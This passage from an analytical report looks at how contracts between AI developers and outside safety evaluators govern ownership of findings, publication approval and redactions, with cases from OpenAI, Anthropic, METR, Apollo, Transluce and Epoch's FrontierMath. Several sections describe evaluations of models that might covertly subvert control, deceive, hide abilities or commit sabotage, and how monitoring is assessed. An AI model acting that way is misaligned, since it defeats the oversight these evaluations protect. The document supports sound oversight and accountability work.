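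The outcome changes if the evaluator is a nonprofit that values each point of benefit to outsiders at 0.3 of a point to itself. Publication is then worth 40 points to the nonprofit (10 in reputation and 30 for the benefit to outsiders), so if it owns the finding, it rejects the developer's offer of 30 and publishes. If the developer owned the finding, the nonprofit would be willing to pay more than 30 for permission to publish. A rich nonprofit could in principle get the finding published whoever owned it, but a poor one could do so only if it had the right to publish from the start.

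Besley and Ghatak argue in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* that when contracts are incomplete, the party that values a project's public benefits more should own it, even if another party is the key investor. For a safety finding, this would favour a public body or a nonprofit with a safety mission over the developer, even though the developer supplies the model and perhaps most of the money. However, a later discussion paper with the same main title shows that if bargaining does not go smoothly, the best owner also depends on technological aspects of the project, as it does for private goods. Negotiations between developers and evaluators rarely look smooth, so the developer's contribution probably still matters.

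Ownership also affects whether anyone finds the weakness. Suppose that in the effort model, success means discovering something that the developer would suppress. A developer that owns the results gains nothing from this discovery, so it puts in no effort (*E* = 0). The evaluator cannot publish, so it also puts in no effort (*e* = 0).

That exaggerates the problem, because developers often want to know about weaknesses so that they can repair them before attackers notice. But client-owned research is likely to be strong on faults that the developer's engineers can fix in an afternoon and weak on those whose only remedy is to delay or withdraw the product, because the developer has much less reason to help an evaluator find them.

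### Researchers who work on something else

Clients, in turn, complain that researchers take money for one project and spend it on another. Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied this in biotechnology, where a drug company typically pays a smaller firm to do research in return for rights to any drug that results. The smaller firm usually has other projects, some more profitable for it, and many of its scientists care about their academic reputation. They may, for example, want to run extra experiments to satisfy a leading journal when the drug company already has enough evidence to apply for approval.

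If the parties know which compound they are working on, they can list the experiments in the contract. If they don't, Lerner and Malmendier argue that the best solution is to give the drug company an option to end the collaboration without a stated reason and, in doing so, take broad rights to the research, including the right to use it outside the original project.

Invented figures can illustrate the version of the model in Lerner and Malmendier (2008). Focused work produces a drug worth 100 to the drug company and side discoveries worth 10 to the researchers. If the researchers divert their effort to the side discoveries, the drug is worth only 20, but the side discoveries are worth 30. Under a simple contract, the researchers keep the side discoveries either way, so they divert their effort and the company gets a drug worth 20.

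Now suppose the company can either continue the project and pay the researchers 1, or end it, pay nothing and take all the rights. Ending the project halves the value of the drug, because the company must find another partner. The company also gets only 30% of what the side discoveries would be worth to the researchers. After diverted work, ending the project brings the company 10 + 9 = 19, the same as continuing (20 − 1). In their 2005 working paper, Lerner and Malmendier assume that the company ends the project when the two are equal. After focused work, the company would get 50 + 3 = 53 from ending the project and 99 from continuing, so it continues. The researchers therefore receive nothing if they divert their effort and 11 if they don't.

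In a sample of 580 biotechnology agreements, such options were more common when the parties could not specify a lead compound. The relationship was strongest for the research firms with the least money and statistically insignificant for those with plenty. The model predicts this pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant either. Lerner and Malmendier also tested rival explanations. If drug companies were merely unsure how good the researchers were, they should have asked for a right to end the project after a specific failure. That uncertainty would not explain why they asked for an unconditional right to end it, along with a transfer of intellectual property.

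Strong formal rights do not always give a funder control in practice. Lerner and Malmendier describe a 1978 agreement between ALZA, a Californian drug delivery company, and the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. Ciba-Geigy held eight of ALZA's eleven board seats and could guide 90% of ALZA's research through review panels. But ALZA's representatives kept looking for other partners, and its scientists began bypassing the panels. Ciba-Geigy officials believed that ALZA was publishing material it should have kept for the collaboration. They became reluctant to share their own technology because they worried it would leak, and the collaboration ended in 1981.

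A developer can have the same worries about an evaluator that uses its access to collect material for unrelated papers. The staff member who notices a fragment of attack code outside the agreed scope, and wants three more days to look into it, is also proposing work the client did not order. The biotechnology model includes only the two parties' gains, so it counts this extra work as a loss to the client and a private benefit to the researcher. But in safety research, the side discovery may matter more to the public than the commissioned work. A clause that lets the client end the project and take everything would discourage the evaluator from pursuing it.

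### OpenAI's contract terms

Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, but the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces three passages from agreements with outsiders who assess models before release. OpenAI calls the passages illustrative, so they don't show what any particular evaluator signed, and newer agreements can have different publication terms.

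The first passage covers research use. The contractor, which the text calls the supplier, either "retains" the right to use its work product for research, academic publication, science and education, or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence, "as applicable". Ownership therefore seems to vary between agreements, or perhaps between types of work product. The same three conditions apply in both cases:

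- the use must not be commercial
- it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has expressly permitted this in writing beforehand
- the supplier must submit it to OpenAI for review and written approval before any publication or disclosure

Under the first condition, a firm that wrote a set of cyberattack tasks for OpenAI could ask to describe them in an academic paper, but it probably could not use them in a paid test of a rival's model. Much of a good test's value to a commercial evaluator comes from selling it again, and the public benefits when evaluators test different companies' models on the same tasks.

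The second condition depends on what counts as confidential. According to the second passage, this includes information about OpenAI that the supplier receives or has access to in the course of its work, the terms of the agreement, and the supplier's own work product. It excludes information that is public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already had, or that it properly received from someone else. The supplier may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI.

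A finding is therefore confidential as soon as the supplier makes it, even if the supplier used its own methods and the finding reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model. A result such as "the model completed 14 of 40 attacks" has the same status as a document from OpenAI's files. Because the terms of the agreement are also confidential, the supplier might need permission even to explain why it can't comment.

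The third condition covers disclosure as well as publication, so the evaluator in the running example could not tell the government institute or another evaluator about the weakness without OpenAI's written approval. The passage sets no deadline for a reply and does not list acceptable reasons for refusal.

Releasing the model may not free an evaluator to publish its findings. The first passage classes unreleased models, their outputs and any work product made with them as confidential. It applies if the model is not public when the supplier proposes to publish, so an evaluator can test a model in May, wait for its release in June, and then argue that its findings are no longer in this category. But the definition covers each version and snapshot separately. Evaluators often test an earlier version than the one the public gets, as METR did with GPT-4, and a finding about that version could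 stay confidential after the launch. The requirement for approval also continues after release. If an agreement also contains the second passage, all work product remains confidential.

The third passage has more generous terms, but it refers to a "Researcher" rather than a supplier and may come from another type of agreement. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which remain confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. A researcher may include information in a noncommercial publication if OpenAI has approved it or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The second option expressly excludes results from versions that never became generally available. A researcher with such results and no approval could wait out the two years, but by then few people may be using the model.

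| | First passage | Third passage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about an unreleased version | Confidential, and needs written approval | Needs written approval, or a two-year wait if it is not a trade secret |
| Finding about the released version | Still needs written approval | Needs no approval for a noncommercial research publication |
| Commercial use | Outside the research right | Outside the publication exception |

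Under the first passage, a supplier cannot publish its report without OpenAI's approval, even if it retains rights in the report. OpenAI therefore has the residual control right over disclosure, regardless of who owns the work product.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and that it tries to make publication possible. It lists detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that it approved after such a review. The list doesn't show how often OpenAI asked for changes or refused approval, and nothing in the first passage would prevent it from refusing because a finding was embarrassing.

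### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. FrontierMath measures capability rather than safety, and a high score is good publicity, so OpenAI had less reason to hide results than it would have with a test of its safeguards. The case is useful mainly because Epoch later described the ownership terms in some detail.

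Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot, and that Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark and owns all of them. Epoch calls this typical of commissioned work. OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, a holdout set that Epoch was still finalising when it wrote the explanation, OpenAI was to receive only the problems.

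Epoch could test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI's ownership therefore made it the only developer with its own copy of most of the test. Other developers could not privately test their unfinished models on the problems, and other researchers could not check the questions for errors without OpenAI's consent.

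The holdout set addresses part of this problem. If OpenAI had trained a model, even by accident, on the 250 problems whose solutions it held, the model should do noticeably worse on the other 50. But with 50 problems, only a fairly large gap would stand out. If a model solved 12 of them (24%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 37%. OpenAI also had the questions for those 50, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them. A member of Epoch's staff said at the time that there was a verbal agreement not to train on the material. That may have been enough in practice, but a verbal promise is hard for outsiders to verify or for Epoch to enforce.

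The agreement also required Epoch to get permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the benchmark was announced in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions until contributors and others had raised concerns.

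Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its agreement allowed it to tell contributors this, although it could not publicly name OpenAI, and that it should have done so more systematically. Some contributors might have refused to take part, or asked for different terms, if they had known. An evaluator can therefore fail to disclose something important without any instruction from its client.

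Readers of the November announcement could similarly see what the benchmark measured, but not that one of the companies whose models it would rank had paid for it and would own it. ISED lists the relationship between evaluator and developer among five things an evaluator should always report, but the contract prevented Epoch from reporting it without permission.

Epoch promised to change its practice by telling contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and by publicly disclosing sponsorship and access agreements without waiting to be asked. It also began contacting contributors individually. OpenAI had by then commissioned another set of even harder problems, and Epoch said the new disclosure practices would apply to that work. These disclosure promises did not change who owned the original 300 problems.

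### The case for client ownership

Developers have good arguments for owning what they pay for. One comes from economic theory, which holds that the client should own the result if its contribution matters more than the contractor's. In an embedded evaluation or an incident investigation, the developer provides the systems, the logs, and the staff who can explain them, and an evaluator may learn little without generous help. In the worked example, transferring ownership to the contractor halved the client's effort from 0.5 to 0.25. In practice, a developer that expected to lose control of the results might offer fewer documents, an older version of the model, or less of its engineers' time, and readers of the final report would have trouble noticing. Ciba-Geigy's reluctance to share its technology with ALZA shows that even a client with very strong formal rights can hold back.

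Client control can also keep research on the question that needs an answer. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, describe the choice between academic and private research as a trade-off between creative control and focus. They argue that academic freedom can be indispensable for early-stage research. Searching for unknown ways AI models might fail resembles early-stage research and would suffer if a client directed it closely. Testing one safeguard before next month's release is a narrower task, and the developer can fairly insist that the evaluator finish it before starting on something more interesting.

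Contractors might not use ownership well either. The Nobel Prize page describes work by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private firms that run public services. These firms have stronger incentives than public managers both to improve quality and to cut costs at the expense of quality, and the incentive to cut costs is typically too strong. An evaluator that owned its findings might similarly prefer striking results to dull but necessary checks, or take payment to stay silent, like the income-seeking evaluator in the earlier example. Some work would also not exist if clients could not own it. Epoch had tried other funders before it accepted OpenAI's terms, and if it had refused them, FrontierMath might have been smaller or never made.

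These are strong arguments for letting a developer own test code, benchmark questions and commercial applications, and for letting it protect its secrets, but weaker ones for letting it decide whether anyone else learns that its safeguards failed. A contract can separate ownership from control over disclosure. Lerner and Malmendier's model treats rights to the intended drug separately from rights to side discoveries. Aghion and Tirole use their theory to explain shop rights, which let an employer use an employee's invention without owning it. A safety contract could similarly give the developer ownership of the work product and the evaluator a right to report certain findings.

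The FrontierMath agreement came close to this, since OpenAI owned the problems and Epoch could publish the scores. But both parties knew in advance that a benchmark would produce scores, so the contract could include the right to publish them. A contract for safety research would have to define in advance which findings the evaluator may report. Some findings will fall near the edge of any definition, and if the developer decides those cases, it keeps the residual control right in the cases where that right matters most.

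## Who decides what is published

Even when a contract lets the evaluator report certain findings, someone has to decide whether a particular sentence can be published. The evaluator that found the cyberattack weakness could face anything from a complete veto to no restriction.

### Five grades of control

The strictest arrangement gives the developer approval of the whole text. Even a sentence like "the model completed 14 of 40 attacks" must then satisfy everyone the developer chooses to consult, and they can object to its tone as well as its content. METR (2026) stated in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. If the contract sets no deadline, a developer with this right can, without ever refusing approval, delay it until the finding no longer matters.

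Under a looser arrangement, the developer approves only the non-public evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The evaluator in the example could publish its judgement that the safeguards are weak. But if the model is unreleased, the figure of 14 in 40 is non-public, so the developer could withhold it and readers would have to take the judgement on trust.

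A right to redact only listed categories makes publication the default, since the developer must identify each passage it wants removed and name the category it falls into. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a list in September 2026. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Under these rules, the success rate of attacks should stay in the report, while the prompts that produced them could probably be removed. However, news that a safeguard fails can cost a developer sales, which makes it commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. Only the exception for unfavourable findings keeps it in the report, so it matters a lot who applies that exception.

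The evaluator may also have the right to announce redactions and dispute them. The developer can still remove the passage, but readers learn that something is missing and that the evaluator objects. How much this helps depends on what the evaluator may say. Suppose 10 out of 100 reports lose a serious finding to redaction and another 72 lose only harmless details, such as server names. If all 82 carry the same notice that the developer removed confidential information, the chance that a serious finding is missing from any one of them is 10 in 82, or about 12%. Without the notice, readers would have put the chance at 10%, so they learn almost nothing from it. If the evaluator can add that a redaction affects its conclusions, readers can identify the 10 reports that lost a serious finding.

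At the far end of the scale, the developer has no control over publication. This was the case when METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could download. The evaluator may still choose to show the developer a draft or leave out dangerous details. However, it usually has no more access to the model than the public does.

### Promises and negotiations

Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reports that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them access similar to that of employees. OpenAI then published principles under which developers and assessors would agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would control their findings, while developers would protect sensitive information. The principles also give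 developers time before publication to fix the problems assessors find (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

That month, evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in a public letter, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an evaluator's work. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for the view that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payments that depend on the outcome.

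Developers don't have to accept these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that holds out for better terms may lose the work to a less demanding one. A shared minimum standard makes it harder for developers to find a less demanding evaluator, but only if most credible evaluators stick to it. An evaluator that accepts less can still use the standard to show readers how far its terms fell short.

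The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how it should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to settle that themselves. According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

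Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over full reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

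Anthropic's reply partly confirms the report, since a right to approve a new evaluator's text is strict editorial control over that evaluator. OpenAI's description of its standard practice is hard to reconcile with METR's June post, which needed approval, or with the contract passages OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval before any disclosure. OpenAI may have meant only the terms it wanted for embedded work. Few outsiders could have checked either company's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

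### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced a three-tier system on 15 October in which only first-tier evaluators need approval to publish. Reuters reports that second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those of the second tier.

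METR is in the third tier. Anthropic cannot veto its findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover. If METR had found the cyberattack weakness and Anthropic had removed the success rate, METR could tell readers that it thought the removal was unjustified. But this right does not help with material that METR still isn't allowed to see.

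SecureBio started in the first tier, although it had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after SecureBio's review of the August report. A trial period may be a sensible way to build trust, but it gives an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the company that decides whether to promote it. There is no evidence that SecureBio has softened anything, but readers could rule this out more easily if Anthropic published the criteria for moving up a tier.

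### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert efforts to control them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, quotes the disclosure terms on his blog, thezvi. Under these terms, Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential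 information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

OpenAI also controls what Apollo sees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavourable. That promise is harder to check than the similar one about redactions, because an evaluator can tell whether a passage redacted from its own report was embarrassing but may not know what a withheld file contains.

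Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. It can publish information based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it confirmed it from the logs or if OpenAI attested to it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited the conclusions.

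OpenAI has a fair reason for the attestation rule, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. A narrower rule would let Apollo attribute the claim to an unnamed employee, say that it could not confirm it, and print OpenAI's response. Asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI what someone has said, and with a short list of authorised employees, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. Employees with the most worrying information might therefore be especially reluctant to share it.

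Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have access for six weeks from early December to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Over the same period they will also have access to selected tests, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety case. OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Transluce may request more access during the assessment and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

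Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". For evaluators working inside a company, "other non-public information" could cover most of what they see. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

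A separate clause prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Unlike a redaction, this restriction applies whatever the result is, so OpenAI can't use it to withhold only the unfavourable ones. But it also keeps results from the public when they may matter most. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which Apollo Research published two months before its own agreement, argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model but not in the released ones, it can't publish that finding, although the board committee will know about it.

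METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data from the run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but its scope was still unsettled in November.

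Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work is closer to technical support than to an assessment outsiders could rely on.

The main publication terms compare as follows.

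| Agreement | Approval needed to publish | Redactions | Other limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Evaluator may challenge them publicly | – |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined; METR may challenge them publicly | – |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | No | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
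| OpenAI and Transluce | No | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if its conclusions suffered | No results on internal-only models |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics objected to the November terms almost immediately. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and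 had the final say on much of what they would investigate.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that the company expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list.

The access seems to go well beyond ordinary testing before release, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to belittle it, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had called for employee-equivalent access in September and by November was describing its own terms as a first step. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agreed with the other critics. Anthropic's agreement with METR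 shows that a developer could offer access much closer to an employee's at the time.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise. The company calls these agreements a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to hold a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought it a bad sign that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

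Narrow access limits what researchers can conclude as well as the evidence they can gather. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would satisfy every publication term in the agreement without OpenAI having to redact anything.

### Terms for embedded work

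In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues also propose that these agreements give evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could request anything else they needed, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing. Under these terms, the staff member in the running example who noticed a fragment of attack code could ask to follow it up without renegotiating the contract.

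The agreement would also include a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, evaluators might narrow their tests or soften their wording for fear of a lawsuit. The scope is hard to define, since a developer wouldn't want to protect someone who accessed unrelated systems.

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary and a detailed report. A bare statement could mislead people who take the developer's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. A summary is quicker to clear for release than a detailed report, but the parties may argue over what belongs in it. For instance, a developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness.

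Under one proposal, the evaluator would write detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it planned to adopt and how. Earlier exercises gave developers more room to redact. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms.

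Publishing a finding doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, so the paper also sets out how an evaluator could escalate concerns. The evaluator would first go to a senior employee who is formally accountable for safety. This is easy to arrange, but that employee may have reasons to play down bad news or may lack the authority to delay a release. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The value of this step depends on how independent the body is and whether it can compel the company to act.

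In exceptional cases, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would define what counts as exceptional, perhaps a likely breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The evaluator in the running example wanted to do this when the release date did not change. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be reluctant to agree to this arrangement while these assessments are voluntary. METR's first embedded exercise at Anthropic seems to have had no formal escalation process. Anthropic fixed one of the faults within a day, but METR's report does not describe what would have happened if the company had refused.

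### How much control developers need

Developers have real reasons to want control over what evaluators publish. Most of these reasons justify something much narrower than a veto.

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. In the report itself, a right to remove specified technical details is normally enough to protect them. But the worry that Reuters describes is mainly about people taking information to rivals, and control over a report doesn't stop an evaluator from talking to a competitor or joining one. Company-managed devices, activity logs, limits on copies and cooling-off periods before a new job address that problem more directly. METR also restricts who on its own staff knows what.

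Deciding what to publish is hard when the evidence for a finding is itself a trade secret. Suppose a monitoring system fails because of an unusual feature of its valuable design. The evaluator can publish the conclusion, state that the evidence has been withheld, and give the full report to someone with the power to act on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division, with redacted reports for the public and complete ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public cannot examine the evidence under this arrangement, but it still learns that the monitoring fails.

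The developer should be able to remove the prompts that defeat its safeguards, and to delay publication so it can repair those safeguards before attackers learn where to look. The delay needs an end date, or a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished. If a fault has no fix, there is a stronger case for telling people about it in general terms, since they may want to stop using the product.

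An outside evaluator with three weeks' experience of a complicated system can also easily misread a log, and a false accusation from someone with inside access may be widely believed. Giving the company a right to see the draft and correct factual errors by a deadline prevents most of these problems. Brundage and colleagues support this, as long as the company can't influence the conclusions. If the two sides still disagree, the report can print both versions. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve what new evaluators publish while they learn how its models operate. Inexperience is a good reason for a longer comment period or a second reviewer, but a right of approval also lets Anthropic block a correct report.

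The best argument for giving developers broad control over publication is that they may not admit evaluators without it. Suppose ten developers would accept evaluators if they could approve the reports, but only six would otherwise, and each evaluator would find one serious weakness. With approval rights, the developers would allow four of the ten findings to be published. Without them, all six findings would be published. Approval rights would therefore mean two fewer public findings, but four more developers would learn of their own weaknesses. If most of the benefit comes from developers fixing what they are told about, approval rights could be justified despite the lost disclosure.

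Recent experience suggests the trade-off is less severe than this, at least for well-known evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve the report. Anthropic was reportedly seeking strict editorial control on 5 October and had given up its veto over METR's findings by 15 October. But METR has its own funding and a reputation that developers value, and both companies were under unusual political pressure after the summer's incidents. A small evaluator negotiating in a quieter year might have to choose between granting approval rights and getting no access.

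For developers that would otherwise refuse, Charnock and colleagues suggest an exit clause. The developer could block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement. The clause would work better if the public also learned that the evaluator had finished and that the developer had blocked the report. The missing report would then have no innocent explanation, and readers who reasoned like the buyers in Grossman's model would assume the worst. The antidepressant trials suggest that many readers would not, so an exit clause is a poor substitute for a report. It is still better than a general right of approval, which lets the developer suppress a finding secretly.

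## What published reports have left out

A contract sets out what a developer may remove from an evaluator's report but doesn't show what it actually removes. Since August 2025, METR has described some of these changes in notes, footnotes and appendices, and journalists have reported others. These accounts are enough to ask who had to approve each report, what the developer or the evaluator left out, whether the evaluator could disclose the omission, and whether the evaluator thought it affected the conclusions.

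The sample is skewed because nearly all of the cases concern METR, and smaller evaluators may well get worse terms. It also includes only published work, so the cases can show how omissions happen but not how common they are.

### Two reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the omissions in a forum comment. METR had taken out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August, and details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist". Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight.

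An assurance checklist contains assumptions that METR asks the developer to confirm, mostly because METR can't easily check them by testing the model. A later version asked whether anyone had trained the model to hide relevant abilities, and whether METR's access was good enough to draw out the model's best performance. If the model was trained to hide abilities or the access was inadequate, the test results may understate what the model can do. METR has seen the omitted details, so leaving them out need not change its conclusions. But readers would need the exact wording to judge how far those conclusions depend on OpenAI's assurances.

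METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its October 2025 account of its work on gpt-oss-120b. This is an open-weight model, meaning that people can download it and train it further. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it for harmful uses to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and asked METR to review the method. METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, suggest either extra tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model.

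METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported in its published description of the model that it had adopted nine, but METR's tally adds up to eight: five of seven recommendations on drawing out abilities, two of six on extra tests, one of three requests for information, and none for the single suggestion about safeguards. The difference may come from an urgent recommendation that OpenAI give clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, which METR considered only partly addressed.

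The one material change to METR's text concerned the same recommendation. METR had compared OpenAI's published research paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR complied, described the change in a footnote, and said its conclusions remained the same. Readers therefore know that OpenAI has not published its criteria, but they don't know whether the draft included more information about them than the final paper.

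The missing criteria matter because an earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth might have decided whether a later model counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to them. METR was able to say publicly that OpenAI had not disclosed the thresholds, which was probably more useful to readers than the deleted comparison would have been.

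### METR's criteria for judging redactions

In the same month METR also reviewed a report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the redactions as well as the argument, because Anthropic gave METR the text with and without them and asked for public comment. METR applied four criteria:

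- scope, or what kind of information Anthropic removed and how much
- justification, or whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly
- balance, or whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency
- materiality, or whether any redaction bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report

As worded, the materiality criterion is rather narrow. If METR agreed with a claim only because of a secret figure, the criterion wouldn't cover that figure, because it has no bearing on any disagreement, even though readers couldn't check the claim without it. In practice, METR considered which redactions mattered to its assessment as a whole.

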